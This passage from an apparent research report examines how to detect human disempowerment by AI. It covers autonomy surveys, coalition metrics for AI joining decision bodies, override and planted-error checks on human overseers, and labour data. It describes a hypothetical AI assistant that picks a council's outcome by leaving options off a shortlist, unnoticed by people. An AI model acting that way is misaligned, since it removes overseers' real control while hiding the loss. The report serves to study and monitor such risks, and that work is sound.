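The score can range from −9 to 9. A woman who answers 4 for her own values, 3 for rewards and punishment and 2 for blame scores 12 − 6 − 2 = 4, which is close to the average in both countries.

The answers about growing crops and other agricultural production show how far the two measures can diverge.

| Agricultural production | Decide alone | Have no input | Average autonomy index |
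|---|---|---|---|
| Men in Bangladesh | 78% | 2% | 4.34 |
| Women in Bangladesh | 2% | 50% | 4.14 |
| Men in Ghana | 70% | 3% | 4.78 |
| Women in Ghana | 3% | 69% | 3.86 |

Half of the Bangladeshi women had no say, yet women's average autonomy score was only 0.2 points below men's. The gap in Ghana was larger but still under a point.

The link between making decisions and feeling autonomous is similarly weak when women are compared with one another. In Bangladesh, women who made more farming decisions jointly felt more autonomous, but those who made more personal decisions jointly felt less autonomous. In Ghana, neither joint nor sole decisions about farming predicted how autonomous women felt. Seymour and Peterman's models explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in women's autonomy scores, even with age, education, land and household spending included.

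The women may still have noticed their lack of influence, because the index measures whether people act willingly, and someone can willingly do work that another person has planned. Among Bangladeshi women, those who said they acted for rewards or to avoid punishment were also more likely to say they acted on their own values. They may have absorbed social norms so fully that they couldn't easily separate the two motives, which would fit Sen's account. But some respondents find the questions hard to understand, and that confusion could produce the same pattern.

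The reports of who decides are also unreliable. Husbands and wives gave the same account of how they made farm production decisions in 75% of Ghanaian households but only 30% of Bangladeshi ones. For daily tasks in Bangladesh, agreement was 5%, perhaps because each spouse was thinking of their own tasks. The comparison is between two kinds of self-report, so a weak link between them may partly reflect errors in both.

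Asking who makes a decision may also be the wrong way to measure agency. *When Does Decision-Making Reflect Agency?* (Donald, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found that in the rural Philippines, being the decision-maker was only weakly related to the autonomy index for women and not at all for men. For both, the index was strongly related to having input into decisions, and even more strongly to being able to make the decision if they wanted to. Interviews suggested that the "decision-maker" was often the person who carried out a task or took responsibility for it, with few options to choose from. The World Bank gives the example of women who choose their household's water source in a procedural sense but may have no real agency over it. An employee who signs off on an AI system's decisions all day could likewise count as the decision-maker but have little agency.

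Conversely, people can have power over decisions they don't make. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI, 2025) describes a study of over 1,800 adults in rural Kenya, some of whom stayed out of a decision because they trusted someone else to respect their preferences. Leaving a choice to AI could be equally harmless, as long as the AI would choose differently if the person's preferences changed.

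Feeling autonomous is a weak guide to who decides, but people's answers about household decisions still seem to contain real information about power. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research nonprofit, cites an analysis in which women who reported more say in these decisions were also more likely to own land, work outside the home and earn more than their husbands.

### Expecting a loss

The best-known poll results on AI and agency are about the future. In July 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University asked 1,005 US adults how AI was likely to affect "individual agency, the ability to act independently in the world" by 2035. Forty-nine percent expected more negative change than positive, 11% expected more positive than negative, 23% expected a balance, 6% expected little or no change, and 12% didn't know.

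The question was about people in general ten years ahead, so nobody was reporting a loss of their own. Respondents were pessimistic about all 12 human traits in the survey, including empathy, curiosity and trust in shared values. Negative answers exceeded positive ones by 14 to 46 percentage points, and by 38 for agency. Much of that gap probably reflects general unease about AI. But the public may not be unusually gloomy about agency. Elon University's *Poll*, a press release about the survey, lists the traits on which the public was considerably more negative than several hundred experts, and agency isn't among them.

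People who use AI describe their own experience much more favourably. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers interviews that an AI conducted with 80,508 Claude users in December 2025. In these interviews, 81% said AI had at some point taken a step towards what they most wanted from it, and 21.9% raised worries about autonomy and agency. The participants were volunteers who already used Claude, and people can get what they want from AI without having control. Daily chatbot users in the Jigsaw interviews also described personal gains but feared for society.

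Decision-making allows a closer comparison, because the same centre asked both how AI would affect people's decisions and how it had already affected users' own. In the 2025 poll, 48% expected AI to do more harm than good to people's decision-making and problem-solving by 2035, and 16% expected the reverse. In Rainie and Anderson's May 2026 survey, far more AI users said it had improved their own decision-making than said it had worsened it. The two results don't contradict each other, because the first is a forecast and includes non-users, who weren't asked the second question. But a newspaper could report either as what Americans think AI does to their decisions.

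The gap also appears within a single survey. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (October 2026), 52% of US adults agreed that AI would leave most workers with little control over their futures. Yet 40% of workers were extremely or very confident that they would control their own career path, and 50% that they could adapt their skills to their current job. Expectations for others were similar among people who had used a chatbot in the past week, 80% of whom expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, compared with 83% of all adults.

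The 40% isn't reassuring in itself, since the other 60% were at most somewhat confident. The difference between the answers also doesn't show that people are wrong about society. A worker can reasonably expect to keep control of their own career and think that most others won't. Some of the pessimists may be right about 2035, which would make their answers an early warning. Nobody can tell yet, so these polls are hard to use as a warning sign.

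### News, recessions and politics

Crime polls show how long people can keep saying things are getting worse when they aren't. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys between 1993 and 2023, at least 60% of Americans said there was more crime in the country than a year before, although crime fell over most of that period. Far fewer usually said crime was rising in their own area. People have direct experience of their own area but rely on the news for the rest of the country. They also rely on the news for most of what they know about AI in other people's workplaces, so a month of stories about layoffs could lower how much influence they say "most workers" have, even if nothing had changed in their own jobs.

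The news has less effect on people's feelings about their own lives, but it still has some. The economist Angus Deaton studied a Gallup survey that interviewed about 1,000 Americans a day through the financial crisis of 2008. People's ratings of their own lives fell sharply that autumn and had largely recovered by the end of 2010, although unemployment was still high. Deaton also found that asking about politics just before the life question lowered the ratings by more than the worst of the crisis did. If an agency survey added questions about the government just before its agency questions one year, scores could therefore fall by more than they would in a recession.

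Party loyalty can quickly reverse people's survey answers. After Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2016, Republicans' confidence in the economy jumped and Democrats' fell, though both lived in the same economy. If AI becomes a partisan issue, supporters of the party that opposes it may report losing control to it, regardless of what is happening at work.

Recessions are the hardest case because they can also reduce actual influence. A worker with few other job offers has less bargaining power with a manager. A fall in reported control during a recession could therefore be accurate but unrelated to AI.

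These are reasons to expect false alarms, but there is little direct evidence of such alarms. The closest is the labelling experiment that Brookings describes, but it found only a small effect, and the effect was on meaning rather than control.

### Would better questions solve the problem?

One way to address this is to ask about recent, specific decisions. When people are asked "How much control do you have over your work?", their answers may reflect their mood, their politics and whatever they have become used to. The answer to "Of the last five schedules the software proposed, how many did you change?" is a count that doesn't depend on what the respondent thinks is normal, so it should be less affected by response shift and adaptive preferences.

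Donald and colleagues' results offer some support, since changing what they asked about turned a weak relationship with autonomy into a strong one. But their better question was whether people could make decisions if they wanted to, which is more hypothetical than the usual question, not more concrete. They also didn't test whether answers stay accurate as people adapt. Specific questions can still produce wrong answers, as couples' conflicting accounts of their farms show.

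Concrete questions also do little to counter the illusion of control. Participants in *First Impressions* underestimated the AI summary's influence even though they were judging information they had just used. Someone who changed three of five schedules may have made changes that affected nobody. A count of changes also can't include options that the software never offered.

Another reply is to track the gap between felt and actual influence. *First Impressions* measured such a gap by comparing the source that actually swayed people with the one they ranked as more influential, and it suggests showing users the difference. Similarly, in Ueda and colleagues' joystick experiment, the computer set how much influence participants had and recorded how much they felt they had.

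Asking people how much influence they feel they have is useful even when researchers can measure their actual influence, because measuring it is expensive. Researchers might measure it for a few hundred people and use the result to correct a survey of many thousands. The gap between felt and actual influence also matters in practice because people who don't feel a loss are unlikely to organise against it. If Jedlička is right that societies notice what technology is doing to them and resist, the gap should stay small.

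The gap between felt and actual influence can't replace the two separate measures. Suppose a team's felt and actual influence both start at 8 out of 10. After a year of automation, actual influence has fallen to 5 but felt influence only to 7, so the gap has grown from 0 to 2. A year later, both are at 2. The team has noticed the loss, so the gap is back to 0, although the team has lost most of its influence.

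## Do people's reports change before decision share and labour statistics do?

Surveying a team gives no early warning if its members notice only two years later that software has taken over the team's decisions. But early warning is possible, because people's answers about satisfaction and fear have sometimes predicted what happened to them later. It is most plausible where workers lose discretion before they lose their jobs, and least plausible where AI chooses which options people see.

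### Counting who decides

Decision share is the proportion of decisions in a domain that AI makes or effectively settles. It is the most direct external indicator of disempowerment, but Moon and Boudreaux note that there is no widely accepted way to measure it. A simple count can mislead because it gives every decision equal weight. If a hospital's software sets 10,000 appointment reminders in a month and the board makes one decision, to close a ward, the AI's share is above 99.9%, even though people made the most important decision.

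Moon and Boudreaux's formal model, published by the research institute RAND, instead describes which groups can get their way. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach joint decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. In a five-person committee that decides by majority, each of the ten possible groups of three is a minimal decisive coalition.

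The model has three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. An invented example shows how membership changes when AI systems replace people on the committee of five.

| Members | Groups of three with people only | Mixed groups | Groups with AIs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Four people, one AI | 4 | 6 | 0 |
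| Three people, two AIs | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Two people, three AIs | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Each time an AI replaces a person, the AIs' share of the votes rises by 20 percentage points, but people's ability to decide without them drops most with the first replacement, which removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. Once three members are AIs, they can decide any vote on their own, and people no longer can.

Moon and Boudreaux call this pathway AI enfranchisement. Another is human disenfranchisement, in which people stop taking part in the decision. If two of the five members leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide, so the minimal coalition shrinks from three people to two. The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice, such as one AI system whose approval settles everything. A jury that has to be unanimous also has only one minimal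 coalition, all its jurors, so counting coalitions is of little use without knowing who is in them.

The metrics are easiest to apply where there are formal votes, but most workplaces don't hold them. An auditor there would have to work out whose agreement is enough to approve a loan or cancel a project. Coalitions also describe who could get their way, not how anyone behaves. If an AI member always voted as its predecessor would have, the other members would lose little in practice.

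### When AI chooses the options

The remaining pathway, agenda control, is the hardest to detect. Here AI decides which options reach people, and people still cast all the votes.

Suppose three councillors have to spend a grant on a library, a park or a bus route. Ana ranks the library first, then the park, then the bus route. Ben ranks the park first, then the bus route, then the library. Cleo ranks the bus route first, then the library, then the park. If they vote on two options at a time, the library beats the park (Ana and Cleo), the park beats the bus route (Ana and Ben), and the bus route beats the library (Ben and Cleo).

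A council is considering a library, a park and a bus route, and the AI assistant that prepares its papers puts forward the two "strongest" proposals. If the assistant leaves out the bus route, the council chooses the library. If it leaves out the library, the council chooses the park, and if it leaves out the park, the council chooses the bus route. The assistant can therefore pick the winner without casting a vote. People's preferences don't usually form a circle like this, but the assistant could still block a proposal that everyone wanted by leaving it out.

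Any two councillors still form a decisive coalition, so coalition metrics applied only to the vote would show no change. An auditor would have to treat the shortlist as a separate decision and ask who could have put the missing option back.

The councillors might not notice either. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible", because people wouldn't know about the options AI had excluded. Boudreaux also thinks losing agency could feel like a relief, since decisions would seem to get easier. If so, reports of control could stay level or even rise.

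### Overrides and approvals

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI handles one task or many. An organisation could take the override rate from its software logs, which would make it one of the fastest indicators available, but the rate is hard to interpret.

Suppose software recommends a decision on 100 insurance claims a week and gets 20 wrong. An assessor corrects 16 of those and accepts the rest, so the override rate is 16%. A year later, better software gets five wrong and the assessor corrects four. The override rate has fallen to 4%, although the assessor still catches 80% of the errors. But the rate would also be 4% if the software still got 20 wrong and a tired assessor corrected only four.

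A high override rate doesn't prove that people have much influence either. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so dismissing them was mostly a chore.

Planting errors can show whether the assessor is still checking. Airport security has done this for decades with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. But people get worse at finding things that are rarely there. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images of cluttered bags missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Even conscientious overseers may therefore miss a larger share of AI systems' mistakes as those mistakes become rarer.

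Planted errors measure whether overseers notice problems, which is only part of influence. If the assessor flags a bad recommendation and a manager reinstates it, the assessor passes the test but has no effect. The investigator would also have to record what happened to each flagged case.

AI companies can also count how often their users delegate whole tasks. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the share of conversations in which people handed Claude a complete task, with little back-and-forth, had risen from 27% to 39% in eight months. That figure is over a year old and covers the users of one product. It also counts tasks instead of decisions, so a user who delegates formatting a spreadsheet counts the same as one who delegates choosing whom to hire.

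### Jobs in exposed occupations

Employment is easier to count than decisions. The US government publishes national figures about a week after each month ends, but detailed figures for single occupations take much longer. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, so its results could be published within about six weeks of the latest data. By September 2025, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for shocks to their firms. Employment of experienced workers was stable.

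The August 2026 revision (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has data up to June and puts the gap at 19%. The gap compares young workers' employment in exposed occupations with that in less exposed ones, so it isn't the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If employment started at 100 in both groups and grew to 110 in less exposed occupations, a 19% gap would leave exposed occupations at about 89. The gap comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and little of it comes from people leaving their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where AI mainly substitutes for human tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers.

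Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of economy-wide job losses, and they describe their results as early indicators, not proof that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and part of it predates generative AI. It is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect of AI on recent graduates' employment in a government household survey and didn't find one. Unemployment among recent graduates always rises in summer, so they compared June through August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike in 2026, and it didn't rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out anyone who hasn't looked for work in the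 past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching. The resulting rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it didn't increase significantly in 2026 either.

Both results can be right, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop isn't counted in the exposed occupation or among the unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, fits this explanation. It found that among graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

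Asking workers whether they have lost a job to AI also misses some of AI's effects. In *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, Dixon surveyed 1,250 employed Americans in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% said they had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% reported a promotion related to AI. Because everyone in the sample was employed, the survey left out people who had lost a job and not found another. It also couldn't count jobs that people never got because of AI, since applicants rarely know why an employer didn't hire them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see the largest effect in these missed hires.

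### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the part of income that goes to workers in pay and benefits, and most of the rest goes to business owners. It matters for Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis because an economy that needs people less should also pay them a smaller share. In US business outside farming, it fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest level since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*; Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). Crosby reported the figure on 10 September, about ten weeks after the quarter ended.

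Most of the decline in U.S. workers' share of national income happened before generative AI could have caused it. The share was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and 63.9% at the start of 2000, and it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). Economists disagree about how much of the decline comes from weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026).

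The level of the labour share also depends on how it is defined. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses pay and benefits as a share of national income, including farms and government. Anyone who compared that 49.6% with the previous quarter's 52.8%, which uses a different definition, would wrongly conclude that the share had fallen by about three points.

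Labour's share of income can fall without any worker losing pay. Suppose workers receive $54 of a total income of $100, and a boom in AI chips then adds $2 of profit. Workers still receive $54, but their share falls from 54% to about 53%. This could matter for disempowerment, since owners would gain economic power relative to workers. But the workers' own jobs would not have changed, so there is little reason to expect their reports of control to fall before the share does.

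### Call centres

Call centres should be among the first places where labour statistics show an effect from AI, because chatbots can do much of the work. But in the Philippines, one of the industry's main locations, an association of contact-centre firms reports that employment is growing. Outsource Accelerator's *Philippine BPO group says AI creates more jobs than it displaces* gives the association's figures as 1.62 million workers in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025, with 1.73 million forecast for 2026.

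One possible reason is that work is moving between countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that AI could make labour easier to trade across borders by lowering the language barrier. A Philippine agent using AI could replace an American one, and national statistics would show an AI success in one country and a loss in the other.

The Philippine growth may not last. The country's wider outsourcing industry, which includes work such as software and accounting, had 1.89 million workers in 2025, according to *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026) by IBPAP, the industry's main association. IBPAP had expected 2.5 million by 2028, but Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* reports that the association now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million, so employment could fall below its 2025 level. A trade association has reasons to reassure clients and politicians, but IBPAP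 lowered its own forecast.

None of these headcounts measures what call-centre agents are allowed to decide. A call centre could hire more agents while requiring all of them to read out replies written by AI. Its employment figures would improve while its agents lost influence, and researchers could detect that loss only by asking the agents or studying their calls.

### Do feelings predict what happens next?

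*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) provides the best evidence that simple ratings can predict later events. Kaiser and Oswald used surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for 20 to 34 years. Each person rated their satisfaction with their job, home, partner or health, and Kaiser and Oswald checked whether that person changed job, moved, separated or went into hospital the following year.

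Lower satisfaction predicted all four events in all three countries. The pattern also held when Kaiser and Oswald compared each person's ratings over time. Someone who usually rated their job 6 but gave it a 4 this year was more likely than usual to leave. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that people who rated their job 6 out of 7 had about a 10% chance of quitting.

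They also compared a single satisfaction rating with a set of economic and social facts, including income, marital status, education and employer size. For each event, the table gives the percentage of the variation explained by a model with the rating, then by a model with the facts.

| Event the following year | Germany | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing job | 10.3 / 9.0 | 4.4 / 2.0 | 20.0 / 18.6 |
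| Moving home | 9.1 / 8.9 | 17.7 / 17.3 | 19.5 / 22.0 |
| Separating from a partner | 15.4 / 15.1 | 19.2 / 18.0 | 19.3 / 19.1 |
| Going into hospital | 13.5 / 13.2 | 16.2 / 16.5 | 12.7 / 12.9 |

The rating did better than the facts in nine of the twelve comparisons, usually by a small margin. It did worse for moving home in Australia and for hospital stays in Britain and Australia, even though it had an advantage for hospital stays because the facts didn't include any medical information. Both models also included each person's usual likelihood of the event, so the rating itself explains less than the percentages suggest.

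It isn't very surprising that people who dislike their job tend to leave it, since job changes and separations are largely the person's own decisions, and some of those who gave low ratings may already have decided to leave. Disempowerment depends mostly on what employers, governments and AI systems do, so workers' feelings could predict it only if they reflected what others were planning. The ratings also measured satisfaction, not control. Andrew Clark's 2001 study of British workers came closer to measuring control. It found that dissatisfaction with the use of one's own initiative predicted quitting, though less strongly than dissatisfaction with pay and job security did.

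Quitting can also distort a survey of agency. Suppose six employees in an office of ten rate their control at 7 and the other four rate it at 3, for an average of 5.4. If those four leave and nobody replaces them, the average rises to 7, although nobody has gained control. A survey that interviews whoever is employed that year could therefore show a recovery just after a real loss.

### Fear, confidence and unrest

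Fear of losing one's job is a better precedent, because the employer usually makes the decision. The US Health and Retirement Study asks older workers to estimate the percentage chance that they will lose their job within a year. Nathaniel Hendren showed in 2017 that people who gave higher numbers did lose their jobs more often, even compared with people in similar jobs. They seemed to know things the usual statistics didn't include, such as whether the firm had just lost a customer. But respondents' estimates were far too high on average, at about 15%, when only about 3% lost their jobs.

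Answers exaggerated in this way can still serve as a leading indicator. If people always overstate the risk by the same amount, a rise in their answers is still informative. Workers who watch their employer test an AI system might also report less control months before the firm cuts any jobs.

Consumer confidence has the longest record as a forecasting tool, with mixed results. Christopher Carroll, Jeffrey Fuhrer and David Wilcox (1994) found that past values of the University of Michigan's sentiment index explained about 14% of the variation in the growth of American household spending. Once they included past spending and income, sentiment added only about 3 percentage points, so most of what the index seemed to predict could already be predicted from the economic data.

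Consumer sentiment has also caused false alarms. David Blanchflower and Alex Bryson argued in 2021 that sharp falls in consumers' expectations had preceded every American recession since the 1980s, and that the latest fall meant another was beginning, but no recession followed. In June 2022 the Michigan index fell to what was then a record low, mainly because of inflation, while unemployment stayed below 4%. People were accurately reporting a problem, but not the one forecasters were trying to predict. Reports of low control could mislead in the same way if bad management or high rents caused them.

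Reported well-being sometimes falls before political upheaval, even while economic statistics are improving. Gallup classes people as "thriving" if they rate both their present life and their expected future highly. The thriving share fell from 29% in 2005 to about 11% in 2010 in Egypt, and from 24% in 2008 to 14% in 2010 in Tunisia, although income per person was rising in both countries. Protesters overthrew both governments in early 2011.

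However, Gallup pointed out the pattern only after the protests had begun, and a decline is easy to find before an event one already knows about. Greeks also rated their lives much lower during the debt crisis that began in 2009, but they voted governments out rather than overthrowing the state. Judging how good the warning was would require counting every country where well-being fell sharply, including those where no upheaval followed.

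### Testing for a lead

The consumer confidence study shows what a fair test requires. Employment this year closely resembles employment last year, so almost anything that goes along with employment will appear to predict it. The real question is whether felt control improves the forecast once the indicator's own past is included. Economists call this a Granger test, after Clive Granger. With one observation for each occupation in each year, the equation is:

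E(t) = a + b × E(t−1) + c × F(t−1) + d × X(t−1) + error

- E(t) is the external indicator this year, such as the number of jobs in the occupation.
- a is a baseline for that occupation, which allows for lasting differences between, say, nurses and translators.
- b × E(t−1) is the part that carries over from last year's level.
- c × F(t−1) is what last year's felt control adds.
- d × X(t−1) covers other things that forecasters knew last year, such as interest rates or how exposed the occupation is to AI.
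- The error is whatever the equation fails to predict.

If c is zero, felt control adds nothing to the prediction. If lower felt control is an early sign of job losses, c should be positive, since less felt control last year would go with fewer jobs this year.

Suppose a is 10, b is 0.9, c is 4 and the other factors are zero. Employment is measured in thousands of jobs, and felt control, F, in standard deviations from the occupation's normal level. If an occupation had 100,000 jobs last year and felt control was normal, the forecast for this year is 10 + 0.9 × 100 + 4 × 0 = 100. If felt control was half a standard deviation below normal, the forecast is 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 4 × 0.5 = 98. The survey gives a year's warning of a loss of about 2,000 jobs, which could not have been forecast from last year's employment alone.

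Even if c is positive, researchers should still run the equation the other way round, to see whether last year's jobs predict this year's felt control. If only the reversed equation has predictive power, people are reacting to losses that have already happened. Researchers should then use the equation to forecast years that they didn't use to estimate it, because a formula can fit old data well and fail on new data. When there are few years of data, estimating a separate baseline for each occupation makes b too low, which can also distort c. This bias would be serious with five annual surveys and small with thirty.

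The test establishes only that one thing helps to predict another, which is enough for a warning system. Felt control can pass the test without causing job losses, just as a falling barometer can predict a storm without causing it.

Kaiser and Oswald's analysis comes close to this design, since it used the previous year's feelings and allowed for each person's usual behaviour. But the other factors they list don't include whether the person had changed jobs the year before. Someone in a bad new job may be unhappy because of the last move and likely to move again, so part of satisfaction's predictive power could come from that earlier move.

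The main studies of AI at work haven't tested whether people's reports change first, because each has only part of the data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have monthly employment by occupation but no survey answers about control. Britain's Skills and Employment Survey collects those answers, but only every four to seven years. Wang and Li followed the same employees over time but had no external indicator. Nikolova and colleagues tested the opposite order, looking at whether felt autonomy changed after robots were introduced. Combining payroll records with a yearly survey of the same occupations would supply the missing data.

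Publication dates also affect which measure shows a change first. A survey carried out in April could be ready in May, but labour's share for the spring isn't known until late summer, so the survey could show a change first even if both changed at the same time. A yearly survey would usually show a change later than monthly payroll records, unless people's feelings changed months earlier.

### Where reports could come first

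People's reports are most likely to give early warning when workers lose discretion before they lose jobs. The losses often have to happen in that order, because it is hard to automate a job while each worker does it differently. A call centre might first offer its agents suggested replies, then require them to use the suggestions, and finally let AI answer the simpler calls alone. Agents would notice the requirement immediately, but headcount wouldn't fall until AI began answering calls, so their reports would give warning in the time between.

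Earlier automation gives a reason for caution, since British workers' task discretion fell sharply during the 1990s and employment then rose for years. Managers can standardise work for many reasons without ever automating it. The signal may be better in occupations where AI mainly substitutes for people's tasks, because that is where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the employment declines. A researcher could test this by estimating c separately for those occupations and for ones where AI mainly complements workers.

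The way AI is affecting employment so far also weakens the case. If firms respond mainly by hiring fewer young people, the people who lose out never had any discretion at work to report. Older workers still answer the survey, but their reported sense of control could rise or fall. A senior programmer who used to supervise three juniors and now supervises AI agents may feel more in control. The survey would then show rising control in an occupation that was closing to newcomers. Asking young people whether they can get into the work they trained for would give a better early sign, although Fairlie and Wu's results show that even this is hard to detect.

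People who are removed from a decision entirely should notice, but an external indicator could record the change just as quickly. If a bank stops asking its branch managers to approve small loans, the managers know that day, and so does anyone who reads the bank's rules. In such cases, a survey is useful mainly when outsiders can't see the rules or when practice differs from them.

With agenda control, there is little reason to expect people's reports to change first, or at all. People judge their control by the choices in front of them, and those choices still look free. Similarly, most participants in the autocomplete experiments didn't notice that the AI's suggestions were biased. Override rates would probably stay low too, because people would have no reason to reject a shortlist of reasonable options.

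Detecting agenda control would take an experiment. A city could randomly assign half its committees to receive the AI's shortlist and the other half to receive the full list of proposals, then compare their decisions. A consistent difference would show that the shortlist was shaping the outcome, even if members of both groups reported the same amount of control.

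## What survey could serve as a warning system?

A yearly survey of the same people could give early warning of lost influence if it covered particular decisions as well as how much control they feel they have. Researchers would also need to test, in some workplaces, whether people can still change what happens. Most of the survey questions already exist. The harder tasks are interviewing enough people in each occupation and making sure their answers keep the same meaning as people get used to AI.

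### Interviewing the same people every year

The survey should be a panel, re-interviewing the same people each year. If a new sample answers each year, a change in the average may only reflect who took part. In a panel, researchers can see that a translator who reported a lot of influence last year reports little now. They can also keep interviewing people who leave their jobs, so that the average doesn't rise just because those with the least control have quit.

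The survey should add a fresh random sample every year and include people who are looking for work. A panel that followed only its first members would age and shrink, and would miss young people starting work. They are especially important to include because the clearest employment effect of AI so far seems to be that firms hire fewer young people. Fresh samples also help show whether repeated interviews change people's answers. Someone who is asked every year whether they could have refused the software's suggestion may start to notice how rarely they refuse. If long-standing members report less control than newcomers in similar jobs, the interviews may be the reason.

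The sample should include occupations where AI was adopted early, some where it is being adopted now, and some where it is barely used. A recession or an election can change answers in all of them, so the occupations with little AI show roughly how answers would have changed without it. If reported discretion falls by 0.15 standard deviations among translators and by 0.05 among plumbers, the difference of 0.10 is a better estimate of AI's effect than 0.15, though something else may also have affected translators' answers that year.

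Each person would answer once a year, but the organisers could interview a quarter of the panel every three months to get results sooner. The smallest fall that the survey could reliably detect from three months of interviews would be twice as large as from a full year, because the sample would be a quarter of the size.

### The questions

Thirteen short questions would cover the main kinds of influence.

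| Topic | What the survey asks | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Task discretion (four questions) | How much influence the respondent personally has over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them and the quality standards | "A great deal" to "none at all" |
| Team influence (four questions) | How much influence the rest of their work group has over the same matters | The same |
| Life control | How much freedom of choice and control they have over how their life turns out | 1 to 10 |
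| Political influence | How far the political system lets people like them have a say in what the government does | 0 to 10 |
| Latest decision at work: options | Who or what proposed the options | Themselves, a colleague, a manager, software, don't know |
| Latest decision at work: refusal | Whether they could have refused all the options | Yes, only with permission, no, don't know |
| Latest decision at work: changes | Whether they changed anything, and whether the change stood | No, yes and it stood, yes but someone reversed it |

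The first ten questions come from existing surveys. The organisers should copy their wording exactly so they can compare the new answers with past ones. The team questions cover the influence workers have as a group, which questions about individuals miss. Gallie and colleagues found that the share of British workers in teams with a significant say over their tasks peaked at 22% in 2017, then fell to about its 2001 level by 2024.

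The questions about the latest decision are new. They specify the latest because people would otherwise choose a memorable one. One decision reveals little about a worker, but combining answers from many workers reveals a lot about their occupation. Suppose the share of insurance assessors who say software proposed the options rises from 30% to 80% in two years, while their task discretion scores stay the same. That rise could reveal the conditions for agenda control even if no assessor felt a loss, because assessors can report who drew up the list even though they can't report options they never saw. The survey would still miss cases where a manager presents a list that AI wrote.

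The questions should describe what software does and avoid technical terms. *Skills and Employment Survey 2024*, the technical report on Britain's survey (Butt, Moss and colleagues, 2025), describes a trial of new questions with 15 workers, who struggled with the ones about digital technology because the terminology confused them. For example, a warehouse picker may not know whether a headset uses AI, but does know who or what chooses the next shelf.

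The British survey also asks whether people would like more influence over how they do their job. Adding this question would help detect adaptive preferences. If discretion falls and the wish for more influence falls with it, people may be getting used to having less. The political question should come last, since Deaton found that asking about politics can lower people's answers to later questions.

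### Checking what people can change

The most informative check on the survey answers is to plant errors in the cases an overseer reviews, provided that inspectors also record whether each of the overseer's objections changes the outcome. The inspectors would need the employer's permission, and would have to withdraw any planted error the overseer misses before it harms anyone. With 100 planted cases, a catch rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a fall to 60% would be easy to see.

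Override records cost less, but they are informative only alongside the catch rate. If both fall, the overseers have probably stopped checking.

To measure dependence, some members of the panel would spend ten minutes once a year on a familiar task without AI, and researchers would record how much they finished and whether they gave up. The persistence experiments show why everyone needs the same instructions and why researchers should test people before they start to rely on AI. Someone who can't do a task alone is in a weak position to reject the software's version, but worse results wouldn't prove that people had lost influence.

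Employers who volunteer for such tests probably have the least to hide, so a regulator may need the power to choose the workplaces.

### How many people would it take?

The sample size depends on the smallest fall that the survey has to detect. A fall of 0.05 standard deviations is a demanding target, about the size that Nikolova and colleagues associated with a doubling of robots. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of reporting a change when nothing has changed, and want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the target size. For two separate samples, the formula is:

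people per wave = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (size of fall)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall of 0.05, the result is 2 × 7.84 / 0.0025, or about 6,270 people in each wave.

A panel needs fewer people because much of the variation between workers is stable, and comparing each person with their own earlier answer removes it. If answers in the two waves correlate at *r*, the required number of people is multiplied by (1 − *r*). With a correlation of 0.75, it falls from 6,270 to about 1,570.

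That correlation may be too high. It is close to what Tapal and colleagues found for their scale over two months, and answers given a year apart would probably be less similar. With a correlation of 0.5, the panel would need about 3,140 people.

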